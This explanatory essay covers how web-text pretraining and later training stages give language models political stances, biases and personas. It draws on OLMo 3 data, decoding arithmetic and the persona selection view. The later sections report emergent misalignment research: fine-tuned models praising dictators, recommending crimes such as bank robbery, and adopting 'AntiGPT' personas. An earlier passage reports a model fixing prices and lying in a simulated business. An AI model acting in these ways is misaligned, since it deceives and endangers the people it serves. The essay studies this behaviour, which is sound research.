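# How human personality and bias in web text become dispositions of language models

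## How web text becomes a language model, and what a disposition is

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It learns to do this from a corpus, a body of text that now runs to trillions of tokens, most of them from web pages that people wrote for one another. Along with grammar and facts, the model acquires tendencies that resemble those of the writers, including political positions, manners, errors of reasoning, and ways of treating other people. Researchers disagree about how models acquire these tendencies and how far later training can change them.

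Language models can have political leanings and speak as if they were human, and both tendencies need explaining. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) tested three openly documented models on 239 policy statements. Most of the models already leaned left, as their training text did, when they had only been trained to predict text, a task that contains no instruction about politics. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) quote a finished chatbot, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from the AI company Anthropic. Although Claude has no ancestors, it answered a question about why humans crave sugar with "Our ancestors evolved to seek out sugar".

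### From web page to chatbot

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. They make a good example because the institute published the whole process, including the documents, the code and the intermediate versions. The table follows the family's smaller chat model, which has 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

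| Stage | What the model learns to do | Amount | Who wrote the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Predict the next token | 5.93 trillion tokens | People, mostly on the web |
| Midtraining | Predict the next token | 100 billion tokens | People and, for more than half of it, other models |
| Long-context extension | Predict the next token in long documents | 50 billion tokens | Academic authors, plus midtraining text again |
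| Supervised fine-tuning | Predict the reply in a dialogue | 45.4 billion tokens with written-out reasoning, then 3.4 billion without | People and models (prompts), mostly models (replies) |
| Preference optimisation | Favour the better of two replies | About 260,000 pairs | Models |
| Reinforcement learning | Produce replies that score well | About 172,000 prompts | The model itself |

The raw material is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ettinger and colleagues took 104 snapshots of it, from mid-2013 to the end of 2024, containing 252.6 billion documents. Simple rules removed most of these, including pages with banned words in the address, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages in languages other than English. Removing pages that were too short or too long cut the most, about 40% of the pool. Of the 38.7 billion documents left, two thirds were exact copies of others.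 Removing these, along with near-copies and boilerplate, left 9.7 billion documents, under 4% of the original number. A quality filter then scored each page by its resemblance to chosen examples, and the scores determined which pages would appear several times in the training data and which would be left out. None of the rules was based on personality, but keeping only English pages plainly affects whose writing the model is trained on.

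Pretraining is the longest stage and takes over 90% of the computing power that goes into the underlying model. For a text with tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots$ it adjusts the parameters so as to lower

$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

the model's total surprise at each token given the ones before it. If a forum post insults its reader, the model does better by this measure the more probable it made the insult. Politeness earns nothing unless the page was polite. About 76% of OLMo 3's pretraining tokens come from general web pages, 14% from academic PDFs and 7% from computer code; Wikipedia and its textbook sister site supply 0.04%.

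Midtraining continues the same prediction on smaller, more selected text, which in this case includes a lot of mathematics, code and question-answering. At this stage the corpus is no longer mainly written by humans. For example, an OpenAI model rewrote Reddit threads on academic subjects as multiple-choice questions. The rewriting probably preserved the posters' knowledge better than their way of talking. These stages produce a base model, which continues documents and has no settled role in a conversation. When given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions as if it were continuing an exam paper.

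Everything after that is post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns to predict text, but the text is now dialogues. Many of OLMo 3's prompts come from real users (about 302,000 from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots), but models such as DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and GPT-4.1 wrote most of the replies. The team filtered out replies that mentioned other developers, as well as reasoning that reflected "Chinese political values", presumably because they had seen models adopt stances from text written by other models.

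Preference optimisation uses comparisons. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between replies, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot trains against that second model's scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model. OLMo 3's version starts from a measure of how much more probable a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ has become since the stage began, averaged over the reply's length $|y|$:

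$$s(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the same model before this stage. For a chosen reply $y_c$ and a rejected reply $y_r$, training then raises

$$\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_c) - s(y_r)\,]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift. In words: make the chosen reply more probable than it used to be, relative to the rejected one.

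OLMo 3 trained on pairs of replies that no person had ranked. In some pairs, a large model wrote the chosen reply and a very small one wrote the rejected reply, on the assumption that the large model's reply was better. In others, GPT-4.1 judged the replies. The large model tended to write long answers and GPT-4.1 tended to prefer them, so development models trained on these pairs became wordy. The team therefore capped the difference in length at 100 tokens for the conversational pairs. This wordiness came from post-training, or at least grew there, which shows that a model can resemble human writers without having inherited the resemblance from them.

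Reinforcement learning comes last. The model writes several replies to one prompt, and each reply gets a score. The further a reply's score is above the group's average, the more training raises its probability. A program scores mathematics by comparing the answer with the known one, and code by running tests. But about 29% of the prompts for the OLMo 3 chat model are general conversation, where another model scores the replies, so this stage can also shape the chat model's character.

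Pretraining thus uses over a hundred times as much text as supervised fine-tuning. This ratio is weak evidence of how much each stage influences the model, because post-training comes last and focuses on the setting in which people use the model.

### Disposition, trait, stance, bias, persona

Suppose someone asks a model whether the state should pay for childcare three days a week, and the model writes: "Of course it should, only a fool would disagree, and I say that as a mother of three."

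One such sentence proves very little, because models draw each token partly at random and the next attempt may come out differently. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way that holds across wordings, settings and samples. Establishing one therefore requires rephrasing the question, asking it in other kinds of conversation and running it many times.

If the model still answers "of course it should" under that treatment, it has a stance, a consistent position for or against something. "Only a fool would disagree" suggests a trait, a disposition of the kind personality psychology describes, in this case hostility. If the model is hostile in general, it should also insult people when the subject is unrelated, such as bicycle repair. "As a mother of three" belongs to a persona, a character, human or not, whose way of speaking and acting the model can predict and enact. The stance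 and the insult may have come from this persona, and another prompt might produce a persona with neither, such as a childless accountant.

A bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard. The standard has to come from outside the sentence being judged, so nobody can identify a bias from the sentence alone. If the standard is equal courtesy to both sides, a model that regularly calls opponents of free childcare fools, but never supporters of it, is biased. Ceron and colleagues avoid the word "bias" for political positions because readers tend to hear it as a fault that needs correcting.

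In a chat product, the most important persona is the Assistant, the character that answers the user. Marks and colleagues firmly distinguish the Assistant from the underlying model, which produces the Assistant's lines roughly as an author produces a character's. They are willing to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, as one would to any fictional character, but are much more cautious about attributing them to the model.

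### Three ways a trait gets onto a page

In the simplest case, a text expresses a trait that its author has. For example, someone who loses his temper in a comment thread writes a hostile comment. To predict how such a thread continues, a model has to capture something of the participants' goals, style and temperament.

But the trait may belong to someone the author is quoting or has made up. Marks and colleagues print a short story that a base model helped to write. In it, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, but David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. David is disloyal, but the story's implied author might disapprove of him, and a good predictor needs to model both David and the author. Wang and colleagues, whom Marks and colleagues cite, found evidence in GPT-4o that such material matters. A pattern of internal activity strongly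 controls the harmful behaviour a model can develop after training on bad examples, and the same pattern is active on "quotes from morally questionable characters" in pretraining documents.

A text can also describe a trait that nobody in it displays. In an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, also described in Marks and colleagues' survey, a model was trained on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, though that training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. In the same way, an encyclopedia article on narcissism or a news story about rude chatbots could in principle teach a model the behavior it describes.

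Next-token prediction does not distinguish an author's own voice from a character's. This makes it harder to predict a model's dispositions from the personalities of the people who wrote its training text, since gentle novelists may write many violent characters.

### How researchers measure a disposition

In the questionnaire method, a researcher gives the model statements or test items and records which answer it picks. Researchers can also use the probabilities the model assigns to the options, such as "agree" and "disagree", instead of its written answer. They also ask open-ended questions and have a human or model judge score the replies for the trait. Finally, they can give the model a task and observe what it does. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6, told to maximise the profits of a simulated business, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations.

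Ceron and colleagues show how much repetition a careful questionnaire takes. Their statements come from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. Each appears in six versions, among them a negation and a reversal of meaning, and each version under 12 different instructions, which makes 72 prompts. With 30 samples per prompt that is 2,160 answers to one statement and over half a million per model. The stance of model $m$ on a policy $p$ is then the average

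$$\text{Stance}(p,m) = \frac{1}{|J_p|}\sum_{j \in J_p} a_{p,j}\, r_{m,j},$$

where $J_p$ is the set of statements that bear on the policy, $r_{m,j}$ is the model's response from −1 (disagree) to 1 (agree), and $a_{p,j}$ is 1 or −1 according to whether agreement counts for or against the policy. A score near 1 or −1 indicates a steady position. Scores near 0 are harder to interpret: the model may waver on every statement, or it may firmly support half of a policy and firmly oppose the other half. The repetition guards against accidents of wording, but whether ticked boxes predict conduct is itself in dispute.

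### Four views, and where they part

The proportions view is that a model reproduces the mix of opinions and manners in its corpus, so a surplus of left-leaning pages produces a left-leaning model. The learned-characters view, set out by Marks and colleagues, is that pretraining teaches the model many personas and post-training selects and refines one of them as the Assistant. The later-training view is that the developer's dialogues, preferences and rewards determine the model's character, and the corpus supplies little more than the means of expressing it. The test-artefact view is that personality scores mostly reflect the format of the test, which would leave much less inheritance from web text to explain.

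Several questions divide these views, and most can be tested by experiment. One is whose writing gets through the crawl and the filters, which matters a great deal if models copy the proportions of their training text, and less if a few vivid characters are enough to shape a model. Another is whether changing the training text while holding the rest fixed changes the model, and whether it does so in the direction the text would suggest. A third is whether traits appear during pretraining or only once training on dialogues begins. If a trait from the corpus survives fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning intact, that would count against the later-training view. The test-artefact view would be weakened if questionnaire scores predicted how a model behaves outside questionnaires.

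## The view that a model reproduces the proportions in its corpus

The simplest of the four views is that a model has the same leanings as its training text, to about the same degree. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a survey of the field, "Bias in pretraining data turns into bias in outputs." On this view, a model can become prejudiced without anyone intending it, because prejudices are among the regularities it learns from human writing.

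### From word vectors to web text

The view predates chatbots. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) tested it on GloVe, a program that gives each word a vector (a list of numbers) calculated from the words that appear near it in web text. Words that appear near similar words get vectors that point in similar directions.

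Their method imitates the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words under time pressure and psychologists treat a faster pairing as a sign that two ideas are linked. The vector version replaces speed with closeness. For a word $w$, a set $A$ of pleasant words and a set $B$ of unpleasant ones, it computes

$$s(w) = \operatorname*{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w,a) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w,b).$$

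The effect size is the difference between the average $s$ of two groups of words, such as flowers and insects, in standard deviations. It cannot exceed 2. Flowers came out as more pleasant than insects, with an effect size of 1.50 (1.35 in the original test on people), and European American first names came out as more pleasant than African American ones, with an effect size of 1.41 (1.17 in people). Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warned that the effect sizes for words and people are not strictly comparable, because the first measure variation among words and the second variation among people.

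The same technique also recovered facts, such as the share of women in various occupations. The arithmetic does not distinguish facts from prejudices, so Caliskan-Islam and colleagues wrote that "bias is the regularities discovered". Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan dropped "necessarily" from the title of the version that *Science* published in 2017, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, but kept the argument.

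That work treated web text as a record of human culture in general. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) examined whose culture it records. OpenAI built the training set of GPT-2, an early large language model, from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey had found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's editors found that only 8.8% to 15% were women or girls. Harassment further limits who contributes, and Bender and colleagues cite cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but not the senders. They concluded that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in English web text than in the population, and that models trained on this text would amplify them.

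The proportions view concerns only the share of pages that express an opinion, which can differ from the share of people who hold it. A model could therefore reproduce the proportions in its corpus exactly and still misrepresent public opinion.

### Why prediction copies frequencies

For models that write, the view follows from the training objective. Take a context that occurs many times in the corpus, and let $f_v$ be the fraction of those occurrences that continue with token $v$. If the model gives that token probability $p_v$, its average surprise in this context is

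$$-\sum_v f_v \log p_v \;=\; -\sum_v f_v \log f_v \;+\; \sum_v f_v \log \frac{f_v}{p_v}.$$

The first term on the right depends only on the corpus, so training cannot change it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and equals zero only when every $p_v$ equals $f_v$. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities match the corpus's frequencies.

Suppose 60% of comparable passages take stance A and 40% take stance B. A model that gives A probability $p$ has an average loss of $-0.6\ln p - 0.4\ln(1-p)$. The loss is 0.693 at $p = 0.5$, reaches its minimum of 0.673 at $p = 0.6$, and rises to 0.984 at $p = 0.9$. As $p$ approaches 1, the loss on each stance B passage grows without limit, and so does the average. Pretraining therefore penalises a model for exaggerating the majority stance. The loss has no term for truth. As Aboulalaâ (2026) writes in *The Probabilistic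 Structure of Large Language Models*, high probability means "typical, not correct".

Contexts longer than a few words almost never recur exactly, so a model that stuck to the corpus's literal frequencies would give every new sentence a probability of zero. Aboulalaâ explains that the network avoids this by giving similar contexts similar internal representations, so what it learned from one passage carries over to others. Which passages count as "comparable" therefore depends on the network, and an outsider cannot simply look it up.

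### How decoding turns a majority into a habit

The model supplies probabilities, and a separate procedure, called decoding, picks the words. Its main setting is the temperature $T$. If the model gives two options probabilities $p$ and $q$, decoding at temperature $T$ changes the odds between them from $p/q$ to

$$\left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^{1/T}.$$

At a sampling temperature of $T = 1$, the output follows the model's probabilities exactly. Setting $T = 0.5$ squares the odds, so 60 to 40 (odds of 1.5) becomes 2.25 to 1, a probability of 0.69. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest option, so its probability becomes 1.

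| Share of passages with stance A | $T = 1$ | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 0.2$ | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1 |

The top row shows how a small majority can become a fixed disposition. Moderate temperatures hardly change a 51% majority, but greedy decoding gives the majority answer every time. If A stays slightly more likely however the question is worded, the model will answer A to every version, and its answers will look as consistent as those of a model whose corpus contained only A.

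This arithmetic assumes that a single token expresses each stance, which is often false. Suppose the 60% for stance A is split among "yes" (0.25), "certainly" (0.20) and "absolutely" (0.15), while everyone who takes stance B writes "no" (0.40). Greedy decoding always picks "no". Even at $T = 0.5$, stance A falls from 0.60 to 0.44. Decoding favours the most likely wording, so it favours the majority opinion only if its holders tend to phrase it alike.

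Measurements of how temperature affects these proportions are mixed. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) had models generate preferences among travel destinations, and lower temperatures gave the five most likely destinations a larger share in all six settings. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B write stories about people in 60 occupations. The share of female protagonists was 0.786 at $T = 1$ and only 0.817 under greedy decoding. But this average could hide large shifts toward one gender within occupations, since it would barely change if every nurse became a woman and every carpenter a man.

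*DIF* (2025), a benchmark of implicit bias, found no clear pattern between temperature and bias scores. But it used the most common of three answers to each question, which itself mildly amplifies the model's preferences. If a model choosing between two options picks one 60% of the time, that option will be the most common of three answers 65% of the time.

The largest effect occurs in diffusion language models, which start from a blanked-out text and fill it in over several passes. Their decoders also choose which blanks to fill first. When Che and colleagues prompted one of these models, LLaDA, for a story about a manager, the model assigned a 66% probability to a woman, but its default decoder wrote a woman in only 21% of the stories. That decoder draws a word for every blank and keeps the most probable draws, so it often discards a rarer pronoun. Che and colleagues estimate that this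 multiplies the odds of the more common option by about 2.3, enough to turn a 40% option into a 22% one. The decoder also tended to fill in male-leaning context before it reached the first pronoun. The decoder therefore introduced a bias that anyone judging LLaDA by its stories would have attributed to the corpus.

Post-training can amplify a model's biases, as decoding can. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked successive versions of OLMo 3 to make 4,442 arbitrary choices, such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", 30 times each at a temperature of 0.6. They counted a choice as biased if one answer made up more than 65% of the samples. The pretrained model was biased on 17.8% of the prompts, and the figure rose to 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning, 46.2% after preference optimisation and 51.5% after reinforcement learning. Since the temperature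 stayed the same, post-training must have narrowed the probabilities themselves. The argument that a model matches the frequencies in its corpus applies to next-token prediction, but preference optimisation and reinforcement learning train the model on different objectives.

### Political text and political answers

Ceron and colleagues made the most direct comparison so far between the proportions in a corpus and the leanings of a model. They used a questionnaire of 239 statements to score each model's stance on eight policy issues, from environmental protection to migration, then measured the training text on the same issues.

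Whole corpora were too large to classify, so the researchers drew uniform random samples of 500,000 documents from OLMo 3's pretraining corpus and 200,000 from most of the others. They left out code, mathematics and pages not in English. Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4-31B, then labelled each document left, right or neutral according to its vocabulary ("estate tax" or "death tax"), the positions it took and what it emphasised or omitted. If one label was neutral and the other was left or right, the researchers used the left or right label. If one was left and the other right, they used Gemma's.

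| Training text | Left | Right | Left documents per right document | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| OLMo 3 midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| OLMo 3 supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| OLMo 3 preference optimisation | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |
| Falcon2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
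| Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, and by far the most in the fine-tuning dialogues. This is compatible with the claim that white supremacist and misogynistic views are overrepresented online, because a corpus can lean left overall and still contain more white supremacist text than one would expect from opinion polls.

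For the last column, a third model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether documents supported or opposed each policy. The text's stance is $(S-O)/(S+O)$, where $S$ is the number of supporting documents and $O$ the number opposing. In the sample from Falcon2's corpus, 839 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 217 opposed it, for a stance of 0.59. Each correlation compares eight such scores with the model's eight. The headline figure of 0.88 is the mean over seven pairs of model and dataset (the six in the table, plus OLMo 3's final chat model paired with the preference data). Pythia's 0.66 is not statistically significant, partly because so many of its answers were invalid.

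#### How accurate were the labels?

On 2,923 American news articles with human labels, the pair of classifiers found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. On documents from OLMo's own corpus, it found 89% and 81% respectively. Because it missed more left-leaning documents in both tests, the true left-to-right ratios may be higher than the table shows. The stance judgements had an average precision of 78%, with a low of 69% for law and order, and found 84% of the relevant documents. People also found the task hard. Two human annotators agreed well on the environment (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but much less on restrictive financial policy (0.48).

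Mislabelling neutral documents as political could matter more. The classifiers labelled 14% of the neutral news articles as political, and the test on corpus documents contained no neutral ones, so nobody knows how often they mislabel ordinary web pages. Over 90% of each corpus is neutral, so even a 2% error rate would put about 9,000 false labels among the 28,456 documents labelled political in the OLMo 3 pretraining sample. The later stance judgements would catch some of these mistakes, which would reduce the error in the correlations but not in the table's ratios.

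#### What a correlation over eight issues can establish

The correlation of 0.88 supports the proportions view less strongly than its size suggests. The left tends to support four of the eight policies, such as a larger welfare state, and to oppose the other four, such as restrictive migration policy. Any left-leaning text will therefore score high on the first four and low on the others, and so will any left-leaning model, wherever it got its leaning. Two such sets of scores correlate strongly almost automatically. The best evidence of a match beyond this general leaning comes from a single issue, law and order, on which most of the texts and most of the models have only a weak stance.

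The stances of the four pretraining and midtraining corpora also correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, so Falcon2's answers would probably match Pythia's training text about as well as its own. The three model families have separate training data, but if the datasets all lean the same way, the comparison cannot show that a model follows its own corpus in particular.

Correlation also doesn't measure how strong a model's stances are relative to those in its corpus. If they were all exactly twice as strong, the correlation would be 1, but the model would not be reproducing the corpus's proportions. If it were, plotting its stances against the corpus's would give a slope of 1, which is what Che and colleagues test for when they compare a decoder's output with the model's probabilities. A correlation cannot rule out a common cause either. Ceron and colleagues say that their results do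 not show that changing the text would change the model. Showing that requires experiments that alter the text, like those of Feng and colleagues and of Waight and colleagues.

In a sample of 30,000 politically neutral documents, the largest cluster was casual conversation. Much of what models learn about patience, sarcasm and rudeness presumably comes from such pages. A count of left and right documents leaves these pages out, so the political evidence, good or bad, doesn't extend to manners.

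### Whose proportions?

The most serious problem with this view is that a model doesn't have one set of leanings. It will express different opinions about strikes when continuing a trade unionist's blog than when continuing a hedge fund's newsletter. If the model had the average leanings of its corpus, its opinions wouldn't depend on whose text it was continuing.

Defenders have a good reply, and it is already in the mathematics. The loss rewards matching frequencies given the context, so the proportions were conditional from the start. For a context $c$ and different groups of writers $g$,

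$$P(A \mid c) = \sum_g P(g \mid c)\, P(A \mid g, c).$$

If half of the passages on a subject come from writers who take stance A 90% of the time and half from writers who take it 30% of the time, stance A appears in 60% of the passages overall. But if the prompt makes it clear that the writer belongs to the first group, the right prediction is 90%, and a model that still predicted 60% would have learned its corpus badly.

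The results on arbitrary choices fit this reply fairly well. Vo and colleagues first asked models to make these choices directly, then put the same choices into 30 everyday scenarios, such as which butterfly should go on a birthday invitation. Across four fine-tuned models, about three quarters of the fixed answers did not hold in the scenarios. OLMo 3 after supervised fine-tuning chose 42 as its random number 73% of the time when asked directly, but 13% of the time in the scenarios. Some preferences did hold, and the monarch butterfly's share fell only from 100% to 93%. The answers that held were also more likely to match what the pretrained model already preferred.

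But models do not condition on context as exactly as the formula requires. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) examined what an earlier OLMo model wrote about the food and clothing of 110 cultures. The model tended to name items that were extremely common in its corpus, whichever culture the prompt mentioned. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gives a formal account of such errors, in which a frequent association from pretraining outweighs the evidence in the prompt. In the example above, a model told exactly who is speaking would answer somewhere between 90% and 60%, because the overall majority would still influence its answer.

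If this reply can be used to attribute every surprising answer to a context that called up different passages, no answer could count against the view. To test the view, someone has to say in advance which passages are comparable and then count them. That is feasible for a statement about childcare but much harder for a user's question to a chatbot, because the web contained few real conversations with capable AI assistants before such assistants existed. The nearest passages might be advice columns, customer service transcripts or science fiction about robots, which differ widely in their proportions of almost everything.

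## The view that a model learns many characters and training selects one

A model that predicts different opinions for different writers must in some way infer who is writing. The learned-characters view builds on this inference and adds that each character's traits come as a set. On this view, post-training selects the Assistant from the characters a model has learned, so a character that is rare in the corpus could become the one every user meets. That could not happen if a model had only the average leanings of its training text.

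### Authors, simulators and roles

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrated the idea on a miniature encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each a list of ten statements by one author. A third of the authors believed a set of statements A, a third believed a set B, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Andreas trained a small network to predict the articles without telling it who wrote them. Of the articles it generated, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and 36% only with an author who believed both sets. The network reproduced the proportions of its corpus, as the proportions view would predict, but it also kept each author's beliefs together.

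By the fifth statement, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. That is probably close to the limit, because if A and B are equally large and share no statements, an author who believes everything will draw the first five from a single set one time in 16, and no reader could then distinguish that author from one who believes only that set. Andreas also steered the network by starting it from the average internal state for A articles, after which it wrote A statements 89% of the time.

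Andreas claimed that real language models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations then affect what the models write. One example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 on 82 million Amazon reviews. A single unit in the network tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, well enough to classify film reviews with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write praise or complaints, respectively. Andreas did not conclude that such networks have beliefs of their own. The encyclopedia network contradicted itself from one article to the next.

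A few months earlier, in September 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus had drawn a similar distinction in the essay *Simulators*. AI safety researchers in the 2010s had compared agents, which pursue goals, with genies, which follow orders, and oracles, which answer questions. According to *janus simulators*, a commentary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, janus argued that GPT was none of these and compared it instead to the laws of physics, which have no plans of their own but can produce a person with plans or a rolling stone.

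*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates this view with the game of 20 questions. A chatbot that agrees to think of an object gives answers that fit its earlier ones, without having chosen an object. If the player gives up, asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues think that many characters likewise fit the conversation so far, and that each exchange rules some of them out. On this view, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users and declared its love for them in February 2023, it was playing roles common in human writing, such as the rejected lover, rather than revealing a hidden self.

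The pseudonymous nostalgebraist (2025) pointed out in *the void* that the Assistant is an odd role for a model to play. A model can imitate Barack Obama because it was trained on his speeches, but the first chatbots had no real AI assistants to imitate, and the developers' descriptions left most of the character's personality open. Models had to fill in the rest, partly from what people write about chatbots. Writing about each generation of chatbots then enters later training data and helps shape the character that newer models play.

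### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues claim no originality for the basic idea and cite all of these forerunners. They gave it a name, stated it more exactly and collected the evidence. The persona selection model, which is a theory and not a language model, makes four claims:

1. Pretraining teaches a language model a distribution over personas, among them real people, fictional characters and AI systems. The distribution includes many guesses about the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative.
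2. Post-training updates this distribution. Each training example is evidence about the Assistant, and it adds weight to the personas that would have given that reply.
3. The result is still a distribution, so chance and the content of a conversation continue to affect which version of the Assistant a user gets.
4. The Assistant's traits are a key determinant of what the AI product does. To predict its behaviour, one should ask what the Assistant would do.

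Marks and colleagues also make five concessions. They leave open whether the Assistant explains everything an AI product does. They accept that post-training can teach new skills, such as the syntax for operating software tools, which no character in the corpus knows. They don't think the Assistant is a single consistent persona, because a prompt full of examples in which it obeys harmful requests can make it obey the next one. They also accept that the model doesn't always stay in character. A chatbot asked to repeat the word "company" many times may lapse into text that resembles its pretraining data. Finally, the model may play the Assistant badly. These concessions are reasonable, but together they make the theory much harder to refute.

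"Selection" may also be too simple a description. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the Assistant as a patchwork of fragments from many speakers. If that is right, the Assistant could combine one group's manners with another group's values and resemble no single person in the corpus.

### The arithmetic of selection

Defenders of the proportions view average over groups of writers, and the same formula works for characters. For a context $x$, a possible reply $y$ and characters $z$, the probability of the reply is

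$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid z, x).$$

*R$^2$A* (2026) writes the sum as an integral because characters can vary continuously. It also notes that a network need not have separate parts for choosing a character and for playing it.

The learned-characters view adds that a character's behaviour on one subject is evidence of how it will behave on others, and that training can change the weight given to each character. Suppose the Assistant might be helpful (probability 0.9) or malicious (0.1). In a training example, a user asks for ordinary code and the response contains a security hole the user didn't ask for. A helpful character would write such a response 2% of the time and a malicious one 60%.

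| Character | Weight before | Probability of the insecure code | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.23 |
| Malicious | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.060 | 0.77 |

The last column divides each product by their total, 0.078. If the malicious character gives dangerous medical advice half the time and the helpful one never does, the rate of dangerous medical advice rises from 5% to 38%, even though the example was about code.

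If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security, both characters would probably have supplied it. Since the code would be about equally likely from either character, the malicious character's weight would stay near 0.1. The same code can therefore teach the model different things about the Assistant, depending on the request.

Training can also select a rare character. If the malicious character starts with a weight of only 0.01, two such examples raise it to 0.90. The rarer a character is in the corpus, the more evidence it takes to select it, but post-training can supply a great deal of evidence.

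Real training is not exact Bayesian updating, however. Suppose the model really were a mixture of this kind, with an adjustable score $a_z$ for each character and weights proportional to $e^{a_z}$. Training on reply $y$ would then push each score in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial \log P(y \mid x)}{\partial a_z} = P(z \mid x, y) - P(z \mid x),$$

which is the character's weight after an exact update minus its weight before. For the malicious character this is 0.77 − 0.10 = 0.67. The push is in the right direction, but the size of the step depends on the learning rate, which the developer chooses. A second pass through the same examples pushes the scores again, though it brings no new evidence.

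Training also changes the characters. A training step on insecure code makes the helpful character more likely to write such code too. Once the helpful character writes insecure code as often as the malicious one, further examples no longer favour either, and the model may end up with an Assistant who is kind but writes insecure code. Reinforcement learning fits the Bayesian picture even less well, because it raises the probability of whatever scores well and need not involve text that the model didn't write. Marks and colleagues themselves consider it somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning is simply conditioning on evidence.

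### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, then asked it questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave harmful answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. The second figure is the fairer estimate of how often the model misbehaves. Some answers praised dictators or recommended crimes. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

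When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. Developers now use this technique, called inoculation prompting, by explicitly asking for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in the school play rather than for bullying.

Training is also far from exact updating between two fixed characters. Under exact updating, two examples would have raised the malicious character's weight to 0.99, and 6,000 would have made that character practically certain. Yet even on the selected questions, four in five answers were not misaligned.

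A follow-up by Betley and colleagues is in some ways better evidence, because it doesn't involve anything bad. They trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, for example giving 38 as the number of US states. The bird names and the number of states have little in common except that a 19th-century writer would use both.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong answers about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had the same broad effect on a reasoning model, o3-mini, whose written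 reasoning sometimes named the persona it was adopting, such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT". Because a reward is a number and carries no author's style, Wang and colleagues suspect that training drew on something the model had already learned.

A model trained on insecure code stopped giving misaligned answers after further training on about 200 harmless examples. This would happen if the helpful character was still available and had only become less likely to appear, but it would also happen if the training on insecure code had made only a shallow change. Fine-tuning on natural human-written text produced broad misalignment only when the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. The clearest results come from fine-tuning on deliberately wrong answers written by another model, which are much more uniform than web text.

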